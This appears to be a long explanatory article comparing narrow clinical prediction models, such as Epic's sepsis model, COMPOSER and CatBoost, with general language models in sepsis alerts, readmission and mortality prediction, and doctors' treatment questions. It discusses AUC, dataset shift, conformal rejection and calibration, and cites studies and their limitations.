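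Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained copy silently at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the northeastern United States, so its scores could not influence the staff. Across 198,494 visits in 2024, the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 under three definitions of sepsis, and was 0.89 under Sepsis-3. In 68% of these visits, the patient went home from the emergency department. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was only 0.75. Much of the higher figure seems to come from the easier task of separating people who were well enough to go home from people who were not.

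The way researchers count predictions can matter even more. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, used two methods to evaluate a model on the same 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine in the Boston area. The usual method takes one score per stay. For patients with sepsis, this is the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else it is the highest of the whole stay. This method gave an AUC of 0.86, with six false alerts for each true one. The other method checks the scores hour by hour against whether sepsis followed within eight hours. It gave an AUC of 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one.

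The second method is closer to what a nurse experiences, since alerts arrive one at a time and nobody knows in advance which hours matter. Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to spare their staff, but when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC dropped to 0.53. An early false alarm could mute a later correct one. Tufts used the model without local training, and such training would probably have improved these figures.

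Many hospitals have yet to switch to the better version. Epic responded to the 2026 meta-analysis by saying that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models, as TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports. That is a fair point about the current product, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original sepsis model in August 2025, while 95 used the new one, according to Wong and colleagues.

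### How dataset shift happens, and why the score does not show it

A change in the patients can cause dataset shift. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan switched off Epic's sepsis alerts because nurses said there were too many. COVID-19 patients can have fevers and failing organs without the bacterial infections that a sepsis model mostly learned from. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* treats dataset shift as a possible cause of the excess alerts, but notes that even accurate alerts can disrupt a hospital that is short of staff and beds.

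Recording habits also change, and data can shift when a hospital adopts new treatment guidelines or buys different laboratory equipment, as *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025) describes. These changes may gradually make a model less accurate. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* applied a sepsis model trained on intensive-care records from 2008 to 2010 to patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, of whom about 11 had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had in the earlier period.

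Inputs that reflect clinicians' suspicion are especially prone to shift, because their meaning depends on local practice. Suppose a hospital measures lactate only in patients doctors are worried about. A model trained there can learn to treat having the test as a sign of danger, whatever the result. If the hospital then starts testing everyone on arrival, its risk scores will rise across the emergency department even though the patients are no sicker.

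The score itself gives no warning of any of this, because the formula turns every input into a number between 0 and 1. An invented model with two inputs shows the problem:

$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = -4 + 0.05\,(\text{heart rate} - 80) + 0.8\,(\text{lactate} - 1.5)$$

A patient with a heart rate of 110 and a lactate level of 5.5 has *z* = 0.7, which means a risk of 67%. If nobody has measured the lactate yet, the software may fill the gap with the average value, 1.5. Then *z* is −2.5 and the risk is 8%. If a nurse also types the heart rate as 1100, *z* is 47 and the risk is almost exactly 100%. In all three cases, the screen shows an ordinary percentage. A larger neural network has the same weakness, since its last step is usually a similar formula.

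The second version of Epic's sepsis model is unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no complete blood count, so Epic advises hospitals to disregard those scores. Wong and colleagues therefore calculated the AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 without the patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases at the four systems.

### COMPOSER, a model that can decline to give a score

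*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a narrow model with a more general check for unfamiliar patients, built by researchers at the University of California San Diego. Every hour, the model takes in up to 40 items, including vital signs, laboratory results and age. A neural network gives less weight to old measurements and condenses the record into a short list of numbers. Before estimating risk, the model compares this list with two stored sets of past cases, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. If the new record resembles neither set, the model labels it "indeterminate" and gives no score.

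The comparison uses conformal prediction, a statistical method for judging whether a new case fits with a collection of known ones. It requires a measure of how unusual a case is. COMPOSER calculates how similar the case is to each of the others, adds up the similarities and reverses the sign, so a case that resembles few others gets a high value. It then finds the share of the *M* stored cases that are at least as unusual as the new one:

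$$p = \frac{\text{number of stored cases at least as unusual as the new case}}{M}$$

The new case fails the comparison if *p* is 0.05 or less. COMPOSER rejects it only if it fails against both sets.

For example, ten stored sepsis cases might have unusualness values of 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9. (COMPOSER's own values are on a different scale, but only their order matters.) If a new patient has a value of 6, three stored cases (6, 7 and 9) are at least as unusual, so *p* is 0.3 and the model estimates a risk. If a second patient has a value of 12, no stored case is that unusual, so *p* is 0 and the patient fails this comparison. The model then compares the second patient in the same way with ten patients who did not have sepsis. If the second patient is more unusual than all of those too, the model gives no score.

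With ten stored cases, *p* can only be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, so the cut-off of 0.05 rejects only a patient who is more unusual than all ten. If the new patient comes from the same population as the stored ones, each of the eleven is equally likely to be the most unusual, so the cut-off wrongly rejects the new patient about 9% of the time (1 in 11). With thousands of stored cases, this rate is close to 5%.

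That calculation assumes that the stored cases are a random sample, but COMPOSER's developers selected theirs by how much data was missing and how well the model had handled them, which probably makes the check stricter. Of more than six million hourly predictions, the model rejected roughly 20% of those for patients without sepsis and 8% of those for patients with it. Across the study's six groups of patients, the median share of patients with sepsis whose relevant hours were all rejected was 1.1%.

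The developers trained COMPOSER in San Diego and tested it at Emory, where its AUC was 0.925 in intensive care and 0.938 in the emergency department. In intensive care it raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for an ordinary neural network with the same number of inputs. In a 20-bed unit, that is less than one false alarm an hour instead of about six. Not all of the difference can be attributed to the check, because COMPOSER also handles old measurements differently.

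Like the share of top scores in MASAI, the share of rejected cases can signal dataset shift before the hospital has confirmed diagnoses to count. But the check uses only the inputs. If a new treatment changes what a given set of readings means for the patient, the readings will still resemble earlier cases and the model will still score them. Shashikumar and colleagues also admit that it isn't obvious what staff should do with rejected cases. They suggest sorting these cases by the amount of missing data so that staff could, for example, order the missing tests.

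A patient's outcome can also be hard to predict even when the patient resembles those in the model's training data. *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor to Predict Sepsis Mortality* uses conformal prediction to handle such cases. When the model cannot rule out either survival or death for a patient with sepsis, the model refers the case to a clinician.

### Did COMPOSER save lives?

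In late 2022, two San Diego emergency departments began showing COMPOSER's alerts to nurses. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compares 5,065 sepsis patients from before the change with 1,152 from the five months after it. In the later group, 9.5% died in hospital. A statistical model of earlier trends had forecast 11.4%, so the estimated effect was a fall of 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5), or about 22 fewer deaths. Each nurse received fewer than two alerts a month, and nurses answered just over half of the alerts by saying they would notify a doctor immediately.

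This is encouraging, but the estimate depends heavily on the forecast. Actual mortality was 10.3% before the change, only 0.8 points higher than after it. The rest of the estimated reduction comes from the statistical model's prediction that deaths would have risen without COMPOSER. The study was not randomised and had no comparison hospital over the same months, and the fall was significant at only one of the two sites. Boussina and colleagues also did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

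A weaker model might also help patients if staff use it well, so a low AUC alone does not show whether its alerts are useful. The same paper mentions a small, single-centre randomised project in which patients treated with the help of Epic's score spent more days alive and out of hospital. That result has not yet carried over to other hospitals.

### Adding a language model

COMPOSER reads measurements but not the notes in which doctors and nurses describe the patient. In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025), the San Diego team added a general model to read the notes, creating a hybrid system called COMPOSER-LLM. The system raises an alert straight away if COMPOSER's risk score is above 0.75 and does nothing if it is below 0.5. If the score is in between, the language model, Mixtral 8x7B, searches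 the notes for signs such as confusion, chest pain or a suspected bacterial infection. The software asks the model a yes-or-no question about each sign three times and takes the majority answer.

The system puts the language model's answers into a fixed probability formula rather than relying on the model for the diagnosis. The formula ranks severe sepsis against 18 conditions that can look like it, such as heart failure and pancreatitis. The system raises an alert if sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

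| Emergency patients, October to December 2023 | Share of sepsis cases caught | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER alone | 72.9% | 22.6% |
| COMPOSER with the language model and formula | 72.1% | 52.9% |
| COMPOSER with the language model asked directly about sepsis | 34.4% | 35.1% |

A silent test on new patients in May and June 2024 gave similar results, with correct alerts rising from 25.1% to 58.2%. The real gain is probably smaller, because the scoring used different rules for correct and false alerts. If a patient had sepsis, an alert counted as correct when sepsis was anywhere in the top five, but if a patient didn't have it, an alert counted as false only when sepsis came first. The system can raise an alert whenever sepsis is in the top five, so some false alarms apparently went uncounted.

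Using the notes also reintroduces the problem that Michigan found in Epic's first version. For borderline patients, the system waits until the language model finds a suspected bacterial infection in the notes, and that suspicion may well be the doctor's own. The researchers excluded patients who had already received antibiotics, but a stricter test would count only alerts that came before anyone ordered a blood culture.

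The last row of the table shows that Mixtral, a general model, did badly when it had to make the decision itself. It was much more useful when it answered many small questions about the same notes. But Mixtral dates from 2023 and current models are far more capable, so the result is stronger evidence for this division of labour than against using a general model today.

Broad training did help with free-text notes, which COMPOSER could not use. The researchers had not trained Mixtral on sepsis cases, yet it could pick out about 50 signs from these notes. A general model can also point out that a blood count is missing, or that a heart rate of 1100 must be a typing error, without a specific rule for either, but it may not do so reliably. In the radiology tests described earlier, many general models gave wrong findings with full confidence. A hospital could check for this by deleting the blood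 count from old records and measuring how often the model still gives a definite answer and how often that answer is wrong. It would have to repeat the test after each model update, whereas COMPOSER's cut-off stays fixed until someone changes it.

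## Predicting which patients will die or return to hospital

Hospitals try to predict which patients will die or soon come back, so that staff can arrange a follow-up call, delay a discharge or discuss palliative care in time. These outcomes are easier to label than sepsis, because the record normally gives the date of a death or readmission. The inputs are free-text notes and structured data, which fill fixed fields such as age, diagnosis codes, drugs and blood results. Most narrow models take only structured data, while a general model can take both. Several research teams have run narrow and general models on the same patients, which nobody had done for screening mammograms.

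### Emergency patients who come back

*A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction* (Liu, Brown and colleagues, 2026) studied patients sent home from the emergency departments of Weill Cornell Medicine in New York and Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. The models had to estimate each patient's chance of returning within nine days and needing a hospital bed. This happened after 1,247 of 100,000 visits at Weill Cornell and 106 of 10,000 at Vanderbilt.

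The language-model method has two stages. The model first reads the notes and structured data from the visit and writes a summary of how ill the patient is, including how the symptoms changed and whether treatment helped. It then uses the summary and the structured data to answer yes or no to whether the patient will return and need admission. The researchers also tried adding one, two or three past patients with each outcome to the prompt. The software chose those who shared the most diagnoses, drugs and other entries with the new patient.

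A yes or no does not rank patients, so the researchers took a score from the probabilities that the model computes for its next word:

$$\text{score} = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

If "yes" has a probability of 0.03 and "no" has 0.57, the score is 0.03/0.60, or 5%. A hospital can set a threshold on this score, as it would on a narrow model's score, but it still has to check the score's calibration.

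The narrow models used only structured data and learned from 80% of the visits. One was a logistic regression, in which a fast pulse adds the same amount to every patient's risk score. The other was CatBoost, a program that builds gradient-boosted trees, the method behind Epic's second sepsis model. One of its small trees might raise the predicted risk only if the patient is over 70 and has a pulse above 100. Trees can therefore learn combinations that a simple regression misses, but when the outcome is rare they can also fit chance patterns in the training data.

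At Weill Cornell, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash had an AUC of 0.746 when given three examples of each outcome, compared with 0.723 for CatBoost and 0.691 for logistic regression. In 1,000 random pairs of one patient who returned and one who didn't, Gemini would rank about 23 more pairs correctly than CatBoost. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.044), and the p-value was not adjusted for three examples being the best of four settings. With no examples, Gemini's AUC was 0.703, below CatBoost's.

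Vanderbilt used GPT-5 mini because the hospitals had approved different commercial models. GPT-5 mini's best AUC was 0.789, compared with 0.799 for logistic regression and 0.720 for CatBoost. The difference from logistic regression was not significant (p = 0.389), but with only 106 returns to hospital, the study could easily have missed a real difference. GPT-5 mini did best without examples. Its AUC fell to 0.758 with three examples of each outcome, the setting that had worked best for Gemini in New York.

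Liu and colleagues suggest that the notes added little at Vanderbilt because its structured data already contained most of the useful information. The high AUC of Vanderbilt's logistic regression fits this explanation, but they did not test it directly, and the difference between the two commercial models could also matter. The only language model that both hospitals ran was Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. Its best AUCs were 0.713 at Weill Cornell and 0.730 at Vanderbilt, both lower than the best narrow model's at the same hospital.

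### How the model with the lower AUC caught more patients

Liu and colleagues also counted which returning patients each model flagged in a shared Weill Cornell test set of 18,011 visits, 231 of which led to a return and admission:

| | CatBoost caught | CatBoost missed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini caught | 134 | 30 |
| Gemini missed | 38 | 29 |

CatBoost caught 172 of the 231 patients and Gemini caught 164, although Gemini had the higher AUC on these visits (0.743 against 0.724). This can happen because the AUC covers every threshold, while the number of patients caught depends on the one chosen. Suppose a model gives two returning patients scores of 0.6 and 0.4, and three others 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. It ranks both returning patients above the others, so its AUC is 1, but with a threshold of 0.5 it catches only one of them. A second model gives the returning patients 0.8 and 0.6 and the others 0.7,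 0.3 and 0.1. Its AUC is only 0.83, but at the same threshold it catches both, with one false alarm.

Liu and colleagues set CatBoost's threshold where sensitivity plus specificity was highest on the test patients themselves, which slightly inflates its measured performance. They describe no such tuning for Gemini, which answered yes or no. The model that caught more patients may also have raised more false alarms, so the counts alone don't establish which would be more useful. To find out, a hospital would need to have each model flag the same number of people. Even then, the model with the higher AUC could catch fewer patients if its better ranking came from patients well below the threshold.

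The two models missed some different patients. Flagging everyone whom either model flagged would have caught 202 of the 231, but it would also have included both models' false alarms. Of the 38 patients whom only CatBoost caught, Gemini had rated about 25 as low severity. Its underestimates in the first stage probably carried over into the second.

### Unsupported facts, cost and speed

The summaries can include invented clinical facts, an error the narrow models do not make. About 24% of Gemini's summaries stated at least one clinical fact, most often a medical condition, that an automatic check could not match to the patient's data. For Qwen3-8B the figure was about 22%. The rule-based check covered only Weill Cornell and could not detect a wrong judgement of severity, so the true error rate could be higher or lower. If staff see only the final score, an invented condition can distort just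 one prediction, but if they can read the summary, a later doctor may treat the condition as part of the patient's history.

The general model also costs more to run and is slower. Companies usually charge for language models by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. Gemini's best setting used about 17,600 tokens per patient, or 1.76 billion for 100,000 visits. The paper also gives a figure of about 56,300 per patient, but that is the total for four settings, and a hospital would use only one. Gemini took 1.44 seconds per prediction, compared with about a millisecond for the narrow models.

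A one-second delay per prediction hardly matters when discharging a patient, but it slows large tests. An auditor could rerun CatBoost on 100,000 past visits in under two minutes, while Gemini would take 40 hours to process them one at a time. Training and testing both narrow models took less than three minutes on ordinary processors, so a hospital can retrain them after a dataset shift with little time or computing power.

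### Free text and structured records

*ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that the type of data mattered more than the hospital. It compared 15 generative language models with 5 older text models and 11 conventional ones. Most of the records came from MIMIC, which most studies in this field use. MIMIC is a public collection of anonymised records from a Boston hospital.

GatorTron, a narrow text model that the researchers trained further on labelled cases, predicted death in hospital from the first 24 hours of notes with an AUC of 0.8797. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight general model, reached 0.9075 with no training on the task. However, only 20 of the 200 test patients died, so the gap could be due to chance. The narrow text models also read at most 512 tokens of each patient's notes, while the general models could read 8,192, so some of the advantage may come from having more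 of the record as input.

Narrow models did better than general ones on structured records when they had the full training data. AdaCare, a neural network designed for hospital records, had an AUC of 0.9428 for predicting death, compared with 0.8125 for GPT-5. GPT-5 also did worse at predicting readmission when researchers added structured data to a prompt that had contained only notes. Its AUC fell from 0.8634 to 0.7375.

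Two other studies tested models on structured records from the same Boston hospital. *REACT-LLM* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 language models with 6 conventional models left at default settings. *MedJev* (Lee, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested a domain-specific language model that is small enough to run on a laptop and returns a probability without writing any text. The table gives the AUCs for structured records in all three studies. For Wang and colleagues, it shows the best language model on each task.

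| Study | Outcome | Language model | Best narrow model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Death in hospital | 0.813 (GPT-5) | 0.943 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Readmission | 0.657 (GPT-5) | 0.825 |
| Wang and colleagues | Death in hospital | 0.870 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 0.909 |
| Wang and colleagues | Readmission | 0.523 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 0.733 |
| Lee and colleagues | Death in hospital | 0.926 (MedJev) | 0.902 |
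| Lee and colleagues | Readmission | 0.671 (MedJev) | 0.684 |
| Lee and colleagues | Admission, predicted at emergency triage | 0.745 (MedJev) | 0.809 |

MedJev's lead in predicting deaths was not significant, and its developers had adapted it using notes from the same hospital as the test patients. *GLoC-EHR* (2026) also reports that general models without task training did far worse than every trained model at predicting death, long stays and readmission.

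Language models generally come closer to trained models in predicting deaths than in predicting readmissions and admissions, probably because failing kidneys and very low blood pressure are dangerous everywhere and medical texts describe this at length. Whether an emergency patient gets a bed depends more on local habits and how full the hospital is, which a model can learn only from local records. The pattern has exceptions. *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026) also tests a language-model agent on adult MIMIC patients. The agent predicted death within a year better than every trained model, but it trailed the best ones on both readmission and death in hospital.

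Many of these tests used models that are now old, but a newer model had similar trouble ranking patients by risk. In *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6-Sol short descriptions of people with cancer and asked how long they would survive. For prostate cancer in one of two patient groups, its average error was 5.5 years, compared with 6.6 years for a narrow model trained on similar patients. But the narrow model ranked patients better for all five cancers in both groups.

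A model can estimate survival times with small errors and still rank patients in the wrong order. Suppose two patients live for two and four years. Estimates of 3.1 and 2.9 years are each off by 1.1 years but reverse the order. Estimates of five and seven years are each off by three years but get the order right. A patient asking how long they will live would prefer the smaller errors, but a clinic deciding whom to see first needs the correct order.

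### Why a discharge summary cannot predict a death in hospital

ClinicRealm's highest AUC for death among the MIMIC patients, 0.9789, came from DeepSeek-V3.1 reading discharge summaries. Doctors write these summaries at the end of a stay, when they already know whether the patient has died. Zhu and colleagues removed words such as "expired" and "deceased", but a summary can still indicate a death by describing a decision to stop treatment or by lacking the list of medicines that a living patient takes home. The researchers call this task document classification. It may help a hospital code its old records, but doctors can't use it for advance warning of a death.

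The structured data in their mortality test also ran to the end of the stay, so AdaCare's score of 0.9428 doesn't measure forecasting either. Their readmission test is a better guide to prediction from structured records, because the readmission happens after the data end. The narrow models did best on that test too.

The same document can be a fair input for predicting a later outcome. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, used discharge summaries to predict which people with cancer would die within 90 days of leaving hospital. Some summaries still contained strong clues. Of 176 test patients discharged to hospice care, 149 died within that time. But the doctors knew about the hospice care when the patient left, so a model could legitimately use that information. Without these patients, the AUC of the language model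 Qwen3-8B fell only from 0.858 to 0.840.

### How many past patients a narrow model needs

A narrow model has to learn everything from its examples, so it does worst when a hospital has few of them, as with a rare disease. When Zhu and colleagues trained conventional models on only ten labelled patients, the best had an AUC of 0.8002 for predicting death from MIMIC's structured records. GPT-4o reached 0.8599 with example cases in its prompt, but only 0.7618 without them. Ten examples can be enough for a narrow model when the task is easy, though. CatBoost reached 0.9943 on COVID-19 patients from Tongji Hospital in China after training on ten.

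Bigan and Dufour (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, varied the number of examples more systematically. They predicted deaths from sepsis, the spread of stomach cancer and the type of leukaemia, using data published after the language models' training data ended. The language models saw 10, 20 or 50 labelled patients in the prompt, and the conventional models trained on the same patients. On average, the language models did better with fewer than 50 patients. Their results also changed less when the researchers swapped one small set of examples for another.

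The researchers then replaced names such as "creatinine" with codes such as "C1", rescaled the numbers and removed any mention of medicine. The language models' advantage disappeared. This suggests that the advantage came from what the models had already learned about which results are dangerous, rather than from being better at finding patterns in ten rows of numbers. They will therefore probably perform less well at a hospital whose records use unexplained local codes.

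Lee and colleagues measured how many labelled patients narrow models need to match MedJev. Gradient-boosted trees needed about 100 to match it at predicting admission two hours after arrival, and about 200 at triage. For readmission, conventional models needed about 1,000. They did not match MedJev at predicting deaths, but the study stopped at 1,000 examples and only about 2% of the patients died, so the narrow models had roughly 22 deaths to learn from. The database held more than 265,000 admissions for training, and a large hospital could give the models far more examples than the study did.

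### Predicted risks that are much too high

Early general models were poor at ranking and calibration alike. Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with gradient-boosted trees. One task was to predict which Vanderbilt patients would go home within 24 hours. The trees had an AUC of 0.847, and GPT-4 had 0.629. The researchers also calculated the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

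$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A model that gives every patient a 50% chance always scores 0.25, which is 0.5 squared. GPT-4 scored 0.251 and the trees scored 0.134, so GPT-4's probabilities were no more useful than giving every patient 50%.

Newer language models rank patients much better, but their probabilities can still be far off. MedJev gave patients an average risk of death of 31.2% when only 2.6% died. Lee and colleagues corrected this with a standard formula that has two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*:

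$$\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = a\,\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}} + b$$

With *a* = 1 and *b* = −2.8, for example, a risk of 31% becomes 2.7% and a risk of 80% becomes 20%. As long as *a* is positive, the patients' order by risk stays the same, so the AUC doesn't change. With 50 labelled patients, the average gap between predicted and actual risk fell from about 29 percentage points to about 3. So even a model that needs no training examples needs outcome data from some local patients before staff can treat its percentages as actual risks.

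Showing a model examples in the prompt can hide this problem. Without examples, Qwen3-8B predicted death for 36% of the cancer patients in the study by Zhan and colleagues, although only 16% died. Adding five similar past patients to the prompt cut the share to 18% and raised accuracy from 75.1% to 82.8%, still below the 83.6% that predicting survival for everyone would have achieved. But the average AUC across the cancers fell from 0.858 to 0.818, so the model had become worse at ranking patients by risk. Its predictions depended partly on how many of the example patients had died, even when the researchers chose the examples at random.

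At Weill Cornell, by contrast, examples raised Gemini's AUC, possibly because Liu and colleagues always showed the model equal numbers of patients with each outcome. The mix of outcomes therefore could not raise one patient's score and lower another's. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the two studies also used different models and predicted different outcomes.

A general model's predictions also depend on how the prompt is worded. Zhan and colleagues tested two versions of a prompt that contained no examples. One led the model to predict death for 69% of patients, with an AUC of 0.828, and the other for 36%, with an AUC of 0.858. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, a study of deaths in intensive care after a brain haemorrhage, also found that classifications varied substantially with the prompt. An audit of a general model therefore applies only to the exact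 prompt tested, and the hospital has to repeat it if staff reword the question.

### When a weak model looks fair

Brown and colleagues also compared how often each model flagged patients of each race, sex and age group, and how often it was right about them. GPT-4 without examples had significantly smaller gaps between groups than the gradient-boosted trees in all 12 comparisons. The trees had learned from local records and could have picked up local biases.

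But a model can do well on these measures by treating every group equally badly. A coin toss would flag half of every group, catch half of the true cases in each and show no gap. GPT-4's AUCs of 0.629 and 0.602 were not far above a coin toss, so its fairness may mostly reflect how poorly it told patients apart. Zhu and colleagues found that newer general models, which predict much better, also tended to have smaller gaps than conventional models. This makes it more plausible that general models have a real advantage in fairness, though no model in the study was fair on every measure.

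### Training a language model on outcomes

Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) combined the two approaches in *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* by training a general model on what happened to past patients. They split each patient's notes at a random moment. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote questions from the earlier part, such as whether the patient would need dialysis during the stay, and worked out the answers from the later part. This produced 6,900 questions from 702 admissions.

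The researchers used 6,400 of the questions to train a small add-on to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. For each question, the model gave a probability *p* and received a reward of log *p* if the event happened and log(1 − *p*) if it didn't. A prediction of 90% earns −0.11 if the event happens and −2.30 if it doesn't. Exaggerating confidence therefore loses more than it gains, and the best strategy is to give the probability that the evidence supports.

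On the other 500 questions, the AUC rose from 0.699 before training to 0.799 after it, and the average calibration error fell from 12.7 to 4.0 percentage points. GPT-5 did about as well without this training, with an AUC of 0.795 and an error of 4.2 points. The main benefit is that a hospital could train a model it runs on its own computers to do about as well as GPT-5, and then ask it about many outcomes without building a separate model for each.

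The study did not include a narrow model, so it does not show whether either language model would beat one. A language model supplied the answers, some of which may be wrong. The researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs and used its software for the training.

### Fit a simple local model first

Liu and colleagues advise hospitals to test a model that uses only structured data before they adopt a language model. The other comparisons support this advice, and the test takes little effort. Logistic regression is a good first model to try. *Prediction of 30-Day All-Cause Hospital Readmissions* cites a review that found no overall benefit from more complex machine learning in clinical prediction. The hospital should train the model on older visits and test it on recent ones, using only information that staff would have had at the time.

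A modest AUC alone doesn't justify switching to the general model. The same paper gives a typical range of 0.60 to 0.63 for models that predict readmission for any cause in general populations, perhaps because much of what brings people back is never recorded. The general model is more likely to help if the notes contain information missing from the structured data. It is also the more promising choice if the hospital has fewer than about 50 labelled patients, but the hospital will still need local outcomes to calibrate and test it.

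Both models should score the same recent patients and flag the same number. Suppose 10,000 recent visits led to 125 returns, and nurses have time to phone 500 patients. If the logistic regression's top 500 include 30 of the patients who returned and the general model's top 500 include 34, the general model finds four more. At Weill Cornell's rates, finding those four would use about 176 million tokens and produce about 2,400 summaries containing an unsupported fact.

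## Answering doctors' questions about treatment

Doctors in the United States send more than a million questions a day to OpenEvidence, an AI search engine for clinicians. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) lists some of them. One doctor asked what size separates a lung nodule from a lung mass, and another asked which topical antifungal to use in a skin fold with a draining wound. A narrow classifier can't answer these questions, because it chooses from a fixed list of outputs and nobody could write a list that covers every answer.

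*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a narrow system that Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built into its patient records in 2019 and 2020. The system used decision trees to give reminders about some common conditions. Within a year, it and other improvements helped raise adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90%. The rules worked very well where they applied, but they could not cover the variety of patients that a clinic sees in a day, and staff still often made mistakes in taking histories and diagnosing. Penda later added a general model.

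For open questions, then, the choice is between a general model and a language-model product sold for medicine. Companies and buyers often assume the medical product is safer.

### How the medical products work

OpenEvidence and its competitors use retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a library of journal articles, guidelines and similar sources for passages relevant to the question, then gives the question and the passages to a language model, which writes an answer that cites them. Although the library is curated, the model answers in free text, so these products are domain language models, not narrow models.

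A product that retrieves passages and cites them can fail in all the ways a general model can. It can also retrieve the wrong passages or misuse the right ones, and either error can make the answer worse than it would have been without retrieval. But the citations make individual claims easier to check, since a doctor can open the source.

According to *A new medical AI study found the same flaw* (Lazarus, 2026), OpenEvidence is free to doctors and earns money from advertising. Doximity includes its assistant, Ask, in paid contracts with more than 150 health systems and has physicians check Ask's output against the cited sources.

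### Tests that general models won

*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared three general models with the clinical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. It used 500 MedQA questions, which are in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and 500 HealthBench prompts, which are scored using criteria written by physicians.

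| System | MedQA | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.2% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.6% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.4% | 87.7% |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 75.2% |

The gap on exam questions is modest, and the difference between the two groups' averages was not statistically significant (p = 0.056). The gap on HealthBench is much larger. The medical products lost points mainly for answering incompletely, communicating poorly and missing the context of the question.

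An older OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers. OpenAI also developed HealthBench and the winning model, GPT-5, so the test may have favoured GPT-5's style of answer. The questions are public, and Vishwanath and colleagues acknowledge that models may have been trained on them. Eric Oermann, one of the senior researchers, discloses consulting for Google, which makes Gemini.

An expanded version of the study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, with newer general models and 100 real questions from doctors. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that three physicians from a panel of 12 rated each answer without knowing which system had written it. The general models again received higher ratings. This is better evidence than the benchmarks, although Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved, thinks the rating method favoured models that write fluently.

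Both companies objected. UpToDate said nobody could reproduce the sample, because the researchers had published only some of the questions. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. It says the researchers had asked to use its system to power a competing product, and that it had refused. Oermann stands by the results and says the team disclosed its interests as the rules require.

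### A test that OpenEvidence won

Feng and colleagues got the opposite result in the same month. They showed 149 physicians pairs of anonymous answers to 620 questions that doctors had sent to OpenEvidence, matching each question to the physician's specialty. The answers came from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8.

The main measure was the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost, with ties counted as neither. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored 24.7 points, Claude and Gemini scored close to zero, and GPT-5.5 scored −21.1. Many of the preferences were slight, and OpenEvidence's lead fell to 9.6 points when only ratings of "much better" counted. GPT-5.5 may have scored lower because its answers were brief. Its answer was the shorter one in 83% of pairs, and when its answer was longer, it won about as often as it lost on accuracy. OpenEvidence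 stayed ahead even when its answer was shorter.

The physicians took a median of about two minutes to compare two answers on five measures. That left little time to look anything up, so their accuracy ratings probably partly reflect how convincing an answer seemed. They also agreed only moderately with one another.

OpenEvidence supplied the study's questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. None of the researchers works for the company, and the statistician analysed the results without knowing which system was which. But only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians OpenEvidence emailed completed the survey, so those who did may not be typical.

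In both studies, the kind of system that performed best was the kind doctors had originally sent the questions to. The 100 questions in the *Nature Medicine* study came from a hospital's version of ChatGPT. Doctors may send each tool the questions it handles well, which would have given that kind of system an advantage in each study.

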